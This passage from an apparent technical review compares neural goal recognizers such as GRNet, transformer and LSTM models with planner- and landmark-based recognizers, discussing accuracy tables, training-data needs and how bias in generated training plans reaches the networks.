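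Chiari and colleagues also test how similarity between candidates affects recognition. They measure how recognizable a goal is by weighting its facts as Pereira and colleagues weight landmarks. For RED, with BED and SAD as the other candidates, the weights of the four facts add up to 2.83. They then rescale the total so that 0 means that every candidate shares all the facts and 1 means that no other candidate shares any. RED scores 0.56, and SAD scores 0.75 because it has less in common with the others. In Zenotravel, GRNet did better on more recognizable goals, especially when 30% of the actions were observed. The landmark recognizer's accuracy varied less, but GRNet was more accurate at every level of difficulty.

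GRNet took 0.06 seconds per problem on average, and the landmark recognizer took 1.158 seconds. These times exclude training, when GRNet does its heavy computation. A one-second delay matters in a fast video game or when thousands of problems arrive at once, but either system would probably be fast enough for following somebody through a building.

### How many examples it takes

The comparison above depends on having 55,000 training examples, whereas the landmark recognizer needs none. In Satellite, GRNet scored below 40% when trained on a fifth of the pairs, while the landmark recognizer scores between 74% and 92%.

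The number of examples needed varies greatly between domains. For a later experiment, Chiari trained GRNet's network in stages on shortest possible plans. This was its accuracy with half of the actions observed:

| Training plans | Blocksworld | Depots | Logistics | Zenotravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 16.2% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| 6,000 | 49.5% | 24.8% | 55.8% | 87.8% |
| 12,000 | 57.9% | 60.6% | 62.2% | 87.3% |
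| 18,000 | 62.4% | 74.6% | 65.3% | 87.8% |
| 24,000 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 71.2% | 87.3% |

In Zenotravel, accuracy stopped changing after 6,000 training plans. In Depots, where trucks and hoists move crates, accuracy was still not far above its untrained level at 6,000 plans, then tripled by 24,000. Zenotravel may be easy to learn partly because it has only 66 possible goal facts. The number of facts can't explain all of the variation between domains, because Depots and Logistics have almost the same number (150 and 154) and very different results at 6,000 plans. Anyone applying GRNet to a new domain therefore can't tell in advance how many plans to collect.

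*General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (2025) criticizes GRNet and Amado and colleagues' LSTM for depending on large labelled data sets, and adds that such methods are often hard to interpret. The criticism about interpretability is only partly fair to GRNet, because its fact scores show that "C on B" decided the example above, which a softmax over whole goals would not reveal. It is much harder to find out why the network gave "F on C" only 0.017. Olivato and colleagues' modified loss addresses the criticism about data, and they also designed it to improve recognition when only a few actions are visible.

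### From actions to states

GRNet takes only the names of actions as input. In *Goal Recognition with Deep Learning and Embedded Representation of State Traces* (2023), Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues gave it complete states instead. Each state is a list of zeros and ones recording which facts hold, and an autoencoder compresses the list into 70 numbers. The LSTM, the attention layer, the fact scores and the sum are unchanged. The compressed code is used only for the input, unlike in the work with puzzle pictures, so the output still consists of meaningful facts.

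The researchers compared two ways of training. In *independent* training, the autoencoder learns only to reconstruct states, and the LSTM uses the resulting code as is. *Combined* training starts by training the autoencoder in the same way, then uses the goal recognition loss to adjust it along with the LSTM.

| Recognizer | Depots, 30% | Depots, 50% | Depots, 70% | Zenotravel, 30% | Zenotravel, 50% | Zenotravel, 70% |
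|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRNet, from actions | 60.9 | 75.8 | 86.3 | 77.0 | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| States, independent | 86.8 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| States, combined | 90.3 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 97.7 | 98.7 |

With combined training, accuracy when 30% of the sequence is observed rises by 29 points in Depots and 18 in Zenotravel. Most of this gain probably comes from better evidence rather than a better method. A state shows where every crate and truck is, including the results of actions the recognizer never saw, so gaps in the sequence reduce accuracy much less. Independent training does worse than GRNet in Zenotravel when 70% is observed, which suggests that an encoding good enough to reconstruct a state can still obscure details that matter for the goal.

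Chiari and colleagues removed the last five states of each plan because those states revealed too much about the goal, and they write that GRNet received the corresponding actions. But all six of GRNet's figures are identical to those in the 2022 paper, which used complete plans and a different mix of planners. It looks as if they copied the old results instead of running GRNet again. If so, the state version was tested on the harder task, and its real advantage over GRNet could be larger than the table suggests.

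### A transformer trained on plans

The group next replaced the LSTM with BERT, a transformer that learns language by filling in missing words. Chiari applies the same method to plans. The program splits an action such as "stack B on C" into the tokens "stack", "B" and "C", hides some of the tokens, and trains the network to restore them from the rest of the plan, the start state and the goal. With half of the tokens hidden, the network restored at least 90% of the hidden tokens in all six domains.

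Chiari then added an output for each fact, as in GRNet, and trained the network further on observation sequences from 25,000 plans per domain, this time leaving the goal out of the input. The table shows how many percentage points this version gained or lost compared with GRNet on the test set with 1,000 problems per domain.

| Domain | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | +0.2 | +4.0 | +7.0 | +4.8 | −5.0 |
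| Depots | +3.1 | +15.0 | +14.6 | +10.3 | +4.4 |
| Driverlog | −0.9 | +10.0 | +12.7 | +10.7 | +7.4 |
| Logistics | −6.9 | −2.0 | +1.8 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| Satellite | −1.4 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −4.5 | −5.1 |
| Zenotravel | −6.2 | +4.2 | +7.4 | +2.9 | +1.3 |

The gains are large in Depots and Driverlog, but the transformer is worse in Satellite throughout and mostly worse when only a tenth of the actions are visible. Chiari suggests that it does worse in Satellite because that domain has the fewest and shortest training plans. In Blocksworld, the transformer's accuracy falls from 89.7% to 87.0% when it receives the complete plan instead of 70% of it. Its final training used sequences containing 30% to 70% of the actions, so accuracy may have fallen because complete plans were unlike those sequences.

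The cause of the gains is unclear. The transformer receives the start state, which GRNet does not. It also learned from 154,000 to 252,000 plans per domain before the final training, so the 25,000 plans do not show that it needs less data than GRNet. Chiari acknowledges that collecting so many plans could be a serious obstacle in practice. Without a comparison to an LSTM given the start state and the same plans, the results are weak evidence that transformers as such are better at this task.

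In a 2025 summary of the group's work, Serina reports average improvements of 8% in Depots, 9% in Driverlog and 4% in Zenotravel, but leaves out the other three domains, including Satellite.

### What must still appear in training

Scoring facts replaces the fixed list of goals with a fixed list of facts. For example, adding a 23rd block to the table creates 46 new facts and 90 new actions. GRNet has no outputs for the new facts, so it cannot predict that a block will end up on the new one. It also has no embeddings for the new actions, so it cannot process observations of them. A landmark recognizer would only need the new block added to its problem description.

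Chiari and colleagues propose translating a new block's name into one from training that the current problem doesn't use. Some names are free because each of their Blocksworld problems uses only 7 to 17 blocks. The researchers describe early results as encouraging. This translation should work well if the training examples treated all blocks alike, since no name then carries any special meaning. It doesn't help with a table of 23 blocks, where there aren't enough names, or with a robot that learns a new kind of action, such as sliding a block along the table.

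The transformer relaxes the limit on actions a little. It reads "stack", "B" and "C" as separate tokens, so it can process an action that never occurred in training if each of its tokens did. Like CLERNet, it still has one output for each known fact.

The remaining case is new combinations of familiar facts, on which Amado and colleagues' LSTM failed completely. GRNet's training goals came from randomly generated problems and its test goals from an existing benchmark, so many of the test goals were probably new to it, and its accuracy suggests that it could predict them. But Chiari and colleagues don't report separate results for goals that were in the training data and goals that weren't. A test like the one that gave 0% for the puzzle pictures would settle whether GRNet can predict new combinations, and it would only require dividing the existing test problems into these two groups.

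## Trained networks and planners compared on the same problems

GRNet outperformed a landmark recognizer, but landmarks only approximate what a planner can work out, so this result does not show how a trained network compares with a planner. In 2019, Maynard and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing neural networks in five artificial domains against recognizers that compute plan costs.

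The main domain was navigation. Maynard and colleagues took 20 maps from the video game StarCraft, shrank them to 64 by 64 squares, and placed one start and five goals on each. The agent could move one square at a time in four directions. A program generated 100 paths per map with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which squares to explore. A* finds a shortest path as long as this estimate is never too high. They made it too high at random moments so that some paths contained detours. They used 80% of the paths for training and 20% for testing, and included truncated paths in both sets.

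Three networks were trained separately for each map. A feedforward network and an LSTM took the agent's coordinates as input. A convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, took a picture of the map showing the start, the goals, the open ground and the positions observed so far. The symbolic baseline was Masters and Sardina's shortcut, which compares the cost of reaching each goal from the start with the cost from the agent's last known position.

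### Results in navigation and planning

The convolutional network had the highest average accuracy over ten maps, and the feedforward network also beat the cost-based method. Maynard and colleagues write that the LSTM performed well, but they don't include it among the networks that clearly won. Each map had 20 test paths, so each average covers 200 paths, and an accuracy of 70% could be off by about six points in either direction. A small gap between the LSTM and the cost-based method could therefore be due to chance.

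The other four domains involve planning rather than walking:

| Domain | What the agent does | Candidate goals | Typical number of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | attacks computers on a network | 6 | 8–14 |
| Kitchen | prepares a meal | 3 | 3–8 |
| Blocksworld | spells a word with eight blocks | 21 | 6–10 |
| Logistics | delivers six packages | 10 | 16–22 |

Maynard and colleagues compared a feedforward network with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, using a planner that finds optimal plans for the latter. The network, trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples per domain, was more accurate almost every time. They report only this network's results because an LSTM brought no significant gain.

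The study is therefore better evidence for learning than for recurrence. Its best network in navigation was convolutional, and its published network in planning had no memory. The sequences were also too short to need memory.

### What the networks learned from the path generator

Maynard and colleagues had expected the cost-based method to outperform the networks. They suggest it didn't because A* kept choosing similar routes to the same goal, despite the added noise and even where several routes were equally short. The networks quickly learned these routes, so they could recognize a goal from early steps that, judged by cost alone, fit another goal equally well.

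Suppose a person enters an open hall at its south-west corner. Exit A is six steps east and three north, and exit B is three steps east and six north, so each is nine steps away. A path generator produces paths that always cover the longer side first, which means east for A and north for B. After one step east, both exits are eight steps away, so the cost-based method gives each a probability of 50%. A network trained on the generated paths gives A a probability of nearly 100%, and it is right on every test path from the same generator.

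Some of this advantage would remain if the walkers were less regular. If walkers chose at random among the 84 shortest routes to each exit, two thirds of those heading for A would start east, but only one third of those heading for B. A network could learn this and be right 67% of the time after one step, while the cost formula, which ignores the number of routes, would be right 50% of the time. The rest of the advantage, from 67% to 100%, comes from the regularity of the generated routes.

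Maynard and colleagues argue that such habits are realistic, because people usually take the same road even when others are as good or better. If so, a recognizer should learn them. This is reasonable for one commuter, or a group with shared habits, but the study has no human paths, so it can't show whether people's routes are as regular as the routes A* produces, or whether different people share the same habits. Abdelwahed and colleagues address the same kind of bias in planning benchmarks by generating several plans for each problem.

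A fourth network, a convolutional one, trained on all the maps together, so it had no fixed map to memorize. It gave a probability to every square and could therefore handle any number of goals in any position. Its early predictions were close to 20% accurate, about the same as guessing among five goals. It did better with complete paths, but the last position in a complete path is the goal itself. The cost-based method had no difficulty with different maps, since it needs only a map and the costs it computes from it.

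### How fair the comparison was

Breaking ties at random affects the cost-based method most, because exact ties are common when costs are whole numbers and rare in a network's output. In the hall example, the cost-based method would score 50% after the first step under this rule and 100% under the usual rule in the planning literature. Some of its early losses may therefore come from cases where a tie was the correct result.

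Training and testing on the same map favoured the networks more. The 100 paths on each map had the same start, and each led to one of five fixed goals. The training set therefore contained about 16 paths to each goal, and the test paths probably resembled them closely. Chiari and colleagues also object that each network could recognise only goals from one fixed set.

Maynard and colleagues did not adjust β in the cost-based method to the noisy paths, but this is a smaller concern because β does not affect the ranking when the priors are equal.

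In the planning domains, using an optimal planner made the symbolic method more accurate but very slow. Each prediction took minutes and sometimes hours, whereas the network needed about a minute of training and then about a millisecond per prediction. Maynard and colleagues assume that a planner that accepts longer plans would still take several minutes, but Ramírez and Geffner's own fast, less accurate planner had taken under a minute on Blocksworld. Maynard and colleagues also left the faster landmark recognizers out of the comparison.

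In navigation, the speed advantage depends on which symbolic method one chooses:

| Method | Preparation | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 10 seconds | 10 microseconds |
| LSTM | 30 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Convolutional network, one map | 10 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Convolutional network, all maps | 20 minutes | 4 milliseconds |
| Planner called for each prediction | none | 1 second |
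| Costs computed in advance | 7 seconds | 10 microseconds |

The LSTM was about 250 times as fast as the planner but took 400 times as long as looking up stored costs. Either the LSTM or the stored costs would be fast enough for a camera that records a position every second. The preparation times exclude collecting 100 paths with known goals, which someone would have to do in a real building before any training.

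### Decision trees against an LSTM

In *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques*, Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru (2020) compared XGBoost with an LSTM and with the landmark recognizer of Pereira and colleagues. XGBoost is a non-neural learner that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

They deliberately made the problems hard. In one Blocksworld setting, the two candidate towers differed only in the top block, so the agent's actions could look the same until the end. They also created a banking domain in which clients are paid, open accounts, and buy a house or pay for college. Each domain had one setting with two goals, one of which was the true goal about 80% of the time, and another with five or ten. A planner generated 2,000 or 10,000 training problems for each setting, and the test used 100 further plans. The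 table gives accuracy in percent after 30% and 70% of the actions.

| Setting | Landmarks, 30% | XGBoost, 30% | LSTM, 30% | Landmarks, 70% | XGBoost, 70% | LSTM, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 goals | 76 | 92 | 79 | 86 | 96 | 79 |
| Blocksworld, 5 goals | 23 | 41 | 24 | 64 | 64 | 78 |
| Logistics, 2 goals | 81 | 75 | 79 | 81 | 87 | 79 |
| Logistics, 10 goals | 24 | 44 | 21 | 69 | 47 | 49 |
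| Grid with locked squares, 2 goals | 1 | 94 | 94 | 1 | 96 | 98 |
| Grid with locked squares, 10 goals | 0 | 29 | 11 | 0 | 59 | 21 |
| Banking, 2 goals | – | 100 | 80 | – | 100 | 80 |
| Banking, 10 goals | – | 34 | 9 | – | 74 | 9 |

Including the results at 10% and 50%, XGBoost did better than the LSTM in 21 of 32 comparisons and worse in nine. In three of the four settings with two goals, the LSTM's accuracy was the same no matter how much of the plan it received. It had apparently learned to always predict the more common goal, which gives about 80% accuracy without any goal recognition.

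This failure is especially clear in the banking setting with two goals. Borrajo and colleagues had every client who would later buy a house begin by opening a savings account, so the first action reveals the goal. XGBoost was right every time, but the LSTM reached only 80%. A single LSTM unit could store whether that action had occurred, so the errors must reflect poor training rather than a limit of recurrent networks. The LSTM had only 32 units, trained for ten epochs, and used mostly untuned settings. Borrajo and colleagues acknowledge that tuning should help, but in Logistics with ten goals, training for 50 epochs raised accuracy only to about 47%, and doubling the number of units added less than one point.

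The landmark recognizer's figures for the grid are just as suspect. Its accuracy was 1%. Borrajo and colleagues explain that this domain has no useful landmarks, but guessing between the two goals would still be right half the time, and even always naming the rarer one would score about 20%. Such a low score suggests that the program often returned no usable answer. When the researchers added the prior probabilities, its accuracy rose to 77%, roughly the share of the more common goal.

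The landmark recognizer did best in Logistics with ten goals, where it reached 69% late in the plan and neither learner reached 50%. Borrajo and colleagues suggest that learners struggle there because an agent can make independent deliveries in almost any order, so two plans for the same goal may look very different. They also say that XGBoost treats a plan as a set of actions rather than a sequence. If so, varied order should have hurt XGBoost less than it hurt the LSTM, but XGBoost did no better when given 70% of the actions. The learners may have had too few examples. GRNet, with 55,000 examples, later beat the landmark recognizer in Logistics, though on different problems.

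The landmark recognizer's entries for the banking domain are missing because it cannot represent account balances, so a planner may not be an option in such domains. Where both approaches worked, the landmark recognizer took roughly a thousand times as long as the learners, or more.

### Test plans from a different source

In both studies, the training and test examples came from the same generator. Su (2024), in *Evidence-Based Goal Recognition Using Process Mining Techniques*, trained recognizers on newly generated plans but tested them on the standard collection of Pereira and colleagues. The test covers 15 domains with five levels of observation each, or 75 cases.

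Process mining reconstructs how a process works from records of it. Su's recognizer uses it to learn a diagram for each goal, called a Petri net, of the orders in which agents have performed actions on the way to that goal. It then matches a new observation sequence against every diagram and gives a goal a higher probability if fewer actions fail to fit. The recognizer learns from examples and needs no domain model, like a neural network, and it can also show a user which observed actions count against a goal, as a planner can.

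Su ranked it against four symbolic recognizers with complete domain models. Instead of calling a planner, one of them estimates plan costs with linear programming, a method for optimizing under numerical constraints. The table gives average ranks over the 75 cases, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Recall is the share of problems in which the returned goals include the true one.

| Recognizer | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Speed |
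|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.51 | 2.65 |
| Ramírez and Geffner, LAMA planner | 2.39 | 3.23 | 2.56 | 4.64 |
| Ramírez and Geffner, DUAL-BFWS planner | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.67 | 4.24 |
| Landmarks | 3.55 | 2.17 | 3.75 | 2.03 |
| Process mining | 4.24 | 4.53 | 3.52 | 1.44 |

The journal article on this work, *Fast and accurate data-driven goal recognition using process mining techniques* (2023), describes the learned recognizer's accuracy as comparable with that of methods that need more knowledge. The ranks support this only when accuracy counts every correctly rejected goal as a success. The learned recognizer ranked last on precision and recall. Su attributes part of the gap to the recognizer's parameters, which were chosen to maximize accuracy.

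Su also gives an example in which an agent takes a roundabout walk and, after seven steps, stands close to goal A. A symbolic planner can use its model to calculate that A is now near. The process-mining recognizer can match only the first of the seven steps to the walks it learned from, so it is unlikely to choose A.

On the same 75 cases, Su compared process mining with an LSTM:

| Training plans per goal | Process mining ahead on precision | Ahead on recall | Ahead on accuracy |
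|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 cases | 71 cases | 54 cases |
| 100 | 42 cases | 64 cases | 25 cases |

The LSTM was clearly worse with ten plans per goal and more often ahead on accuracy with a hundred, but Su points out that accuracy favours a recognizer that names only one goal. With ten candidates, naming a single wrong goal scores 80%, while naming the true goal and three wrong ones scores 70%. Precision has less of this bias, and the two methods were close to even on it with a hundred plans.

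The process-mining recognizer ranked low against the symbolic methods on precision and recall, and the LSTM trained on ten plans per goal usually did worse. So with that few examples, a recognizer with a correct domain model would probably have beaten the LSTM too. This is almost the opposite of what Maynard and colleagues found, although the LSTM's settings may again have hurt its performance. Su copied them from Min and colleagues' work on Crystal Island, including a dropout rate of 0.75, which is very high for so little training data.

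### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Serina and colleagues compared CLERNet with an online recognizer that uses a planner to generate a plan for every candidate goal and measures how closely the observed actions match each plan, using landmarks to save time. They report that CLERNet generally recognized goals earlier and ran faster. This extends an LSTM's advantage over planning to online recognition, where the goal has to be recognized while the agent is acting. But CLERNet's training labels came from a domain model, so the study compares two ways of using a domain model. Serina and colleagues also write that learned recognizers can be sensitive to their training data, while symbolic ones are "more robust and general".

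In November 2026, Anschel and Keren tested a GRU against two recognizers that use hand-written models of how agents move. The first, a particle filter, keeps many guesses about the agent's position and movement, advances each one according to the motion model, and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. The second runs a separate Kalman filter for each goal, and each filter keeps a single best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The table shows the percentage of time steps at which each recognizer ranked the true goal first.

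| Setting | GRU | Particle filter | Kalman filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 3 goals | 88.4 | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Simulation, 4 goals | 82.9 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Simulation, 4 goals, long ambiguous paths | 67.8 | 64.2 | 58.7 |
| Cars at roundabouts | 63.4 | 62.7 | 53.1 |
| Pedestrians at intersections | 57.1 | 54.2 | 31.4 |

The GRU was the most accurate of the three methods in every test, but on the real recordings its lead over the particle filter was within the margin of error. Its Brier score was better than either filter's in all three simulations, but on recorded cars it was about level with the particle filter's (0.32 against 0.31), and on recorded pedestrians it was slightly worse (0.39 against 0.36). In the worst tenth of time steps for cars, the GRU gave the true exit a probability of only 0.05, while the particle filter averaged 0.14.

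Accuracy fell between the easiest simulation and the pedestrian data by 50 points for the Kalman filters, 31 for the GRU and 21 for the particle filter. Some of this drop is because the real problems are harder. Anschel and Keren attribute the filters' losses to motion models that do not fit real streets. The GRU had no such model, and they retrained it on real recordings, but none of these came from the test location.

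## How bias in the training examples reaches the network

Duhamel and colleagues supported their claim that learning from data is "unbiased" by corrupting the costs on the map, but they left the training examples intact. The same program generated the training and test walks on their artificial maps, and their real pedestrians all came from video of one street. These tests can show that a network tolerates errors in the map, but not whether it would still work if its training examples were misleading.

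A trained recognizer doesn't need a domain model, but it depends on whose behaviour the records contain, how people labelled that behaviour, and what is missing. In the building with two exits, 70 of the 100 recorded walks that began with the same four steps ended at exit B, so the ideal output for B is 0.70. Suppose staff made 80 of these walks, 64 of them ending at B, and visitors made the other 20, 6 of them ending at B. An output of 0.70 is correct for the two groups combined, but on a Sunday, when only visitors come, the correct probability is 0.30.

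Now suppose the sensor at exit A fails half the time, and the programmer discards walks with no recorded exit. That leaves 70 walks to B and 15 to A, so the network learns to give B a probability of 0.82.

The network can also learn errors from its labels. Duhamel and colleagues' pedestrians never stated their goals, so the researchers inferred each goal from where the person last appeared on camera. Someone who turned round just out of view would have the wrong label. The Crystal Island labels carry a similar risk because they record the next goal a player achieved.

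Testing on held-back records doesn't reveal any of these problems, because those records come from the same people, sensors and labelling rule as the training records. The network that gives B a probability of 0.82 would look perfectly calibrated on such a test.

### When the locked door opens

People heading for B took those four steps because the direct door was locked. If the building manager unlocks it, the route from the entrance S to B shrinks from 14 steps to 8, but B is still 10 steps from n, the point walkers reach after the four steps. Those steps then lead away from B, so anyone who takes them is probably heading for A.

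The network still gives B 0.70, because it receives the same four positions as before. The planner whose map wrongly showed an open door is now right, although nobody has corrected it, and gives A 0.881. The planner whose map correctly showed a locked door is now out of date. If 90 of every 100 people who take these steps now leave by A, the average losses are:

| Recognizer | Probability given to B | Loss while the door was locked | Loss after it opens |
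|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the old records | 0.70 | 0.611 | 1.119 |
| Planner, map with a locked door | 0.527 | 0.673 | 0.738 |
| Planner, map with an open door | 0.119 | 1.528 | 0.327 |

Comparing predictions with the exits people use would quickly reveal an outdated network or an outdated map. If 0.70 were still correct, two or fewer people out of ten would leave by B only about once in 600 such groups. The comparison doesn't reveal the cause, though. With a planner, someone can trace the error to the door, or check the map against the building before anyone walks in. None of the network's parameters represents the door, so the best clue is probably that the records are older than the change.

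The planner is also easier to repair, because the programmer only has to correct one square on the map, while the network needs records of new walks. If the programmer adds these to the 100 old ones, the ideal output for B is still 0.50 after 50 new walks and falls to 0.20 only after 500. Discarding the old records would be faster, but it would also discard useful information about parts of the building that the door doesn't affect.

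This advantage depends on the kind of change. If a café on the way to B closes and people stop taking that route, the walls and doors on the map are still correct, and a planner's user would have to guess how much the café had mattered. New records would show the effect directly.

In *Adaptive goal recognition using process mining techniques*, Su, Polyvyanyy and colleagues (2024) studied when a recognizer should relearn in a changing environment. They used the process-mining recognizer from the previous section and compared three strategies on simulated and real data. More relearning generally improved recognition, but a few well-planned updates were enough to keep performance high. In Su's thesis, which includes this work, the environment changes only between recognition tasks, not while an agent is on its way to a goal. The results don't show how easily an LSTM could adapt, since it may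 need many more examples than process mining does.

### How planners leave their mark on training plans

Few researchers have enough records of real behaviour, so most generate their examples with a planner. Chiari and colleagues, for example, used a planner called LPG to produce GRNet's training plans and labelled each plan with the goal of the problem it solved. These labels are always correct, which can't be guaranteed when labelling people's behaviour. However, the plans show how LPG pursues a goal, which may not be how a real agent would.

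Most goals can be reached by several equally short plans, and a planner has to pick one. It may simply take whichever action comes first in its list. The Blocksworld example with the words RED, BED and SAD shows how much this can matter. RED and BED each have only one shortest plan, and both plans begin by lifting D off B. SAD has two, because the agent can clear away D first or E first. Suppose a network trains on equal numbers of shortest plans for the three words and then sees only an agent's first action. Its ideal output depends on how the planner chose between the two plans for SAD:

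| Planner's choice for SAD | After "lift D off B": RED / BED / SAD | After "lift E off A": RED / BED / SAD |
|---|---|---|
| Always D first | 33% / 33% / 33% | never occurs in training |
| Either, at random | 40% / 40% / 20% | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| Always E first | 50% / 50% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

All three planners use the same correct domain model and find only optimal plans. But a network trained on the plans in the last row learns to rule out SAD when D moves first, so it will be wrong about every agent that builds SAD that way. It would never make this mistake on test plans from the same planner.

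The search method used to generate plans can also bias the training examples. Many planners save time by accepting plans that are longer than necessary. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that this has biased the existing goal recognition benchmarks, because such planners produced the plans. If a planner's time-saving method leads to the same kind of detour in many problems, a network can learn to treat the detour as a sign of the goal.

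Su's thesis shows how much the choice of planner can matter. Su trained the process-mining recognizer once on the lowest-cost plans for each goal and once on plans chosen to differ from one another, then tested both versions on the same standard problems. The varied plans gave higher precision in 10 of 13 domains, while the lowest-cost plans gave higher recall in all 13. The learned diagrams also differed in size. In Driverlog, they averaged 24 transitions with the lowest-cost plans and 591 with the varied ones.

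Generating examples can also leave out certain goals. Su needed 100 different plans for every candidate goal and dropped a problem if the planner couldn't produce them within an hour. The planner used to generate varied plans failed on every problem in two of the 15 domains. A rule like this tends to remove goals that are hard to plan for or can be reached in only a few ways.

### When a habit is worth learning

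Regularities in generated plans can inflate test scores, and may have done so for Maynard and colleagues' networks. But people also have habits, and a recognizer that ignores them loses useful evidence about their goals.

Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who walks either to a grocery in the north-east or to work in the south-east. The grocery is equally quick to reach by starting north or east, but the northern route passes through a park, and the person nearly always takes it. When the person sets off east, a recognizer based only on efficiency can't distinguish between the two destinations. Suppose both destinations are equally common, and every trip to work starts east but only one in ten grocery trips does. Then the probability that a person who sets off east is going to work is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%.

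Elhadad and colleagues tested this on a small grid. They generated ten walks to each of two goals. Walks to one goal always went north and then east, and walks to the other always went east and then south. GRAIL, which learns from examples how agents move towards each goal, scored a perfect 1.0 on the F-measure when given the first 20% to 40% of a walk. A baseline that had learned efficient routes by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which Elhadad and colleagues call effectively chance.

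The result shows that a recognizer can learn a habit from very few examples, although this habit had no exceptions and the opening moves gave away the goal. A planner that happened to break ties in the same way would have produced the same data, so the result doesn't show that the habit was worth learning. That depends on whether the agents the recognizer watches later share the habit. A commuter who likes the park today will probably still like it tomorrow, but another commuter may not, and neither can walk through it if it closes. If every trip then started east, the probability that the commuter was going to work would drop to 50%, while a recognizer trained on the old walks would still put it at 91%. Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only artificial biases in an environment that didn't change.

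### Testing on a second planner's plans

Chiari and colleagues partly tested whether GRNet's accuracy depends on which planner produced the plans. They generated half of its test plans with another planner, LAMA. In five of the six domains, GRNet's accuracy on the two planners' plans differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and it was sometimes higher on LAMA's.

Driverlog, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages, was the exception:

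| Actions observed | Accuracy on LPG's plans | Accuracy on LAMA's plans |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64.9% | 57.9% |
| 50% | 78.1% | 71.5% |
| 70% | 86.2% | 81.6% |

With more than 1,000 test problems per planner, gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. GRNet may have learned patterns in LPG's plans that are missing from LAMA's. But LAMA's plans in Driverlog might also be harder for any recognizer, for example because they contain fewer actions that reveal the goal. Comparing the landmark recognizer's accuracy on each planner's plans could have settled this, because it learned from neither planner, but Chiari and colleagues report its accuracy only on the two sets combined.

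Because the gaps elsewhere are small, GRNet's accuracy probably doesn't depend much on quirks found only in LPG's plans. It could still depend on patterns that LPG's plans share with LAMA's. Both planners use the same domain model, and neither loses track of its goal or changes it partway through, as people sometimes do. If the domain model omits something that affects how real agents behave, such as drivers avoiding a certain road, neither set of plans will reflect it. Similar results on the two planners' plans are therefore weak evidence of how well GRNet would recognize people's goals.

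### Five plans for every goal

Abdelwahed and colleagues criticize benchmarks that treat every observation sequence as a separate problem and don't test how a recognizer performs on different plans for the same goal. For each problem in an older benchmark, they used a planner called SymK to generate five plans for the true goal, then removed actions at random to get five observation sequences. The *Version Coverage Score* is the share of these sequences for which the recognizer finds the true goal. The recognizer counts as resilient on that goal if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

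In their Blocksworld example, the goal is a tower of four blocks, and half of the actions are missing. A landmark recognizer finds the goal in one version out of five, for a score of 0.2. That score passes a threshold of 0.2 but not one of 0.4.

They tested the same recognizer on the whole collection. The table shows its precision in percent at different thresholds:

| Actions observed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
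|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 57 | 45 | 31 | 22 | 13 |
| 50% | 91 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 70 | 54 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |

With 10% of the actions observed, the landmark recognizer's precision falls from 81% to 13%. The fall shows that its answer depends on which actions it is given. Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that even this recognizer "has a planner bias", but it never trained on any plans, so it can't have learned a planner's habits. At most, researchers may have come to favour methods that suit the old benchmark.

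It also overstates that dependence. A recognizer meets a threshold of 0 even if it gets every version wrong, so the first column seems to count every problem as solved. That column probably falls short of 100% only because the recognizer sometimes returns several goals. The fall from 57% to 13% is more meaningful.

Much of that fall would occur without any planner bias. If a recognizer is right 60% of the time and its five results for a goal are independent, it gets at least one version right for 99% of goals and all five right for only 8%. The actual fall is smaller than independence would predict. A recognizer that got all five independent versions right for 13% of goals would get at least one right for more than 99%, but the observed figure is 57%. The five versions therefore tend to succeed or fail together, which suggests that the goal matters more than the choice of plan.

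Randomly removing actions accounts for some of the remaining variation. When only 10% of a plan is visible, the recognizer may see just one or two actions, so it could easily give different answers for two samples from the same plan. With complete plans, where the versions differ only in the plan, precision drops by just two points. But complete plans are easy to recognize, so the choice of plan could still matter when little of it is visible. The researchers could have tested this by comparing five samples from one plan with one sample from each of five plans.

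The five plans may also differ in efficiency. RED has only one plan with six actions, so a planner asked for five plans would have to add four longer ones. Some of the recognizer's errors may come from wasted actions rather than an unfamiliar order.

No published study appears to have calculated the Version Coverage Score for a trained network, although a planner's biases could do the most harm there. The closest experiment is Su's comparison of process mining with an LSTM, in which the training plans came from different planners than the standard test problems. Some test actions never occurred in training, so Su had to give them all a single "unknown" label. Su didn't test the LSTM on new plans from the training planners, so there is no way to tell how much accuracy it lost because the planners changed.

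### A test that separates goals from the generator

A better test would change only the planner. Researchers could train a network on one planner's plans, then test it on new plans from that planner and on another planner's plans for the same goals and start states, with the same share of actions visible. They should also run a landmark recognizer on both test sets to check whether the second is harder. If the network's accuracy fell by 15 points and the landmark recognizer's by 3, roughly 12 points of the network's original accuracy would probably have come from patterns specific to the first planner's plans.

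Researchers could also do this with only one planner, by shuffling the order in which it considers equally good actions and generating the test plans again. A network trained on plans that always clear away E first would then start to miss SAD, while a network trained on a mixture would be largely unaffected.

Testing the network from new start states would show whether it has learned more than the usual routes from one place. Duhamel and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test, using maps with new obstacles, starts and goals, but the walker was the same path-finding program as in training.

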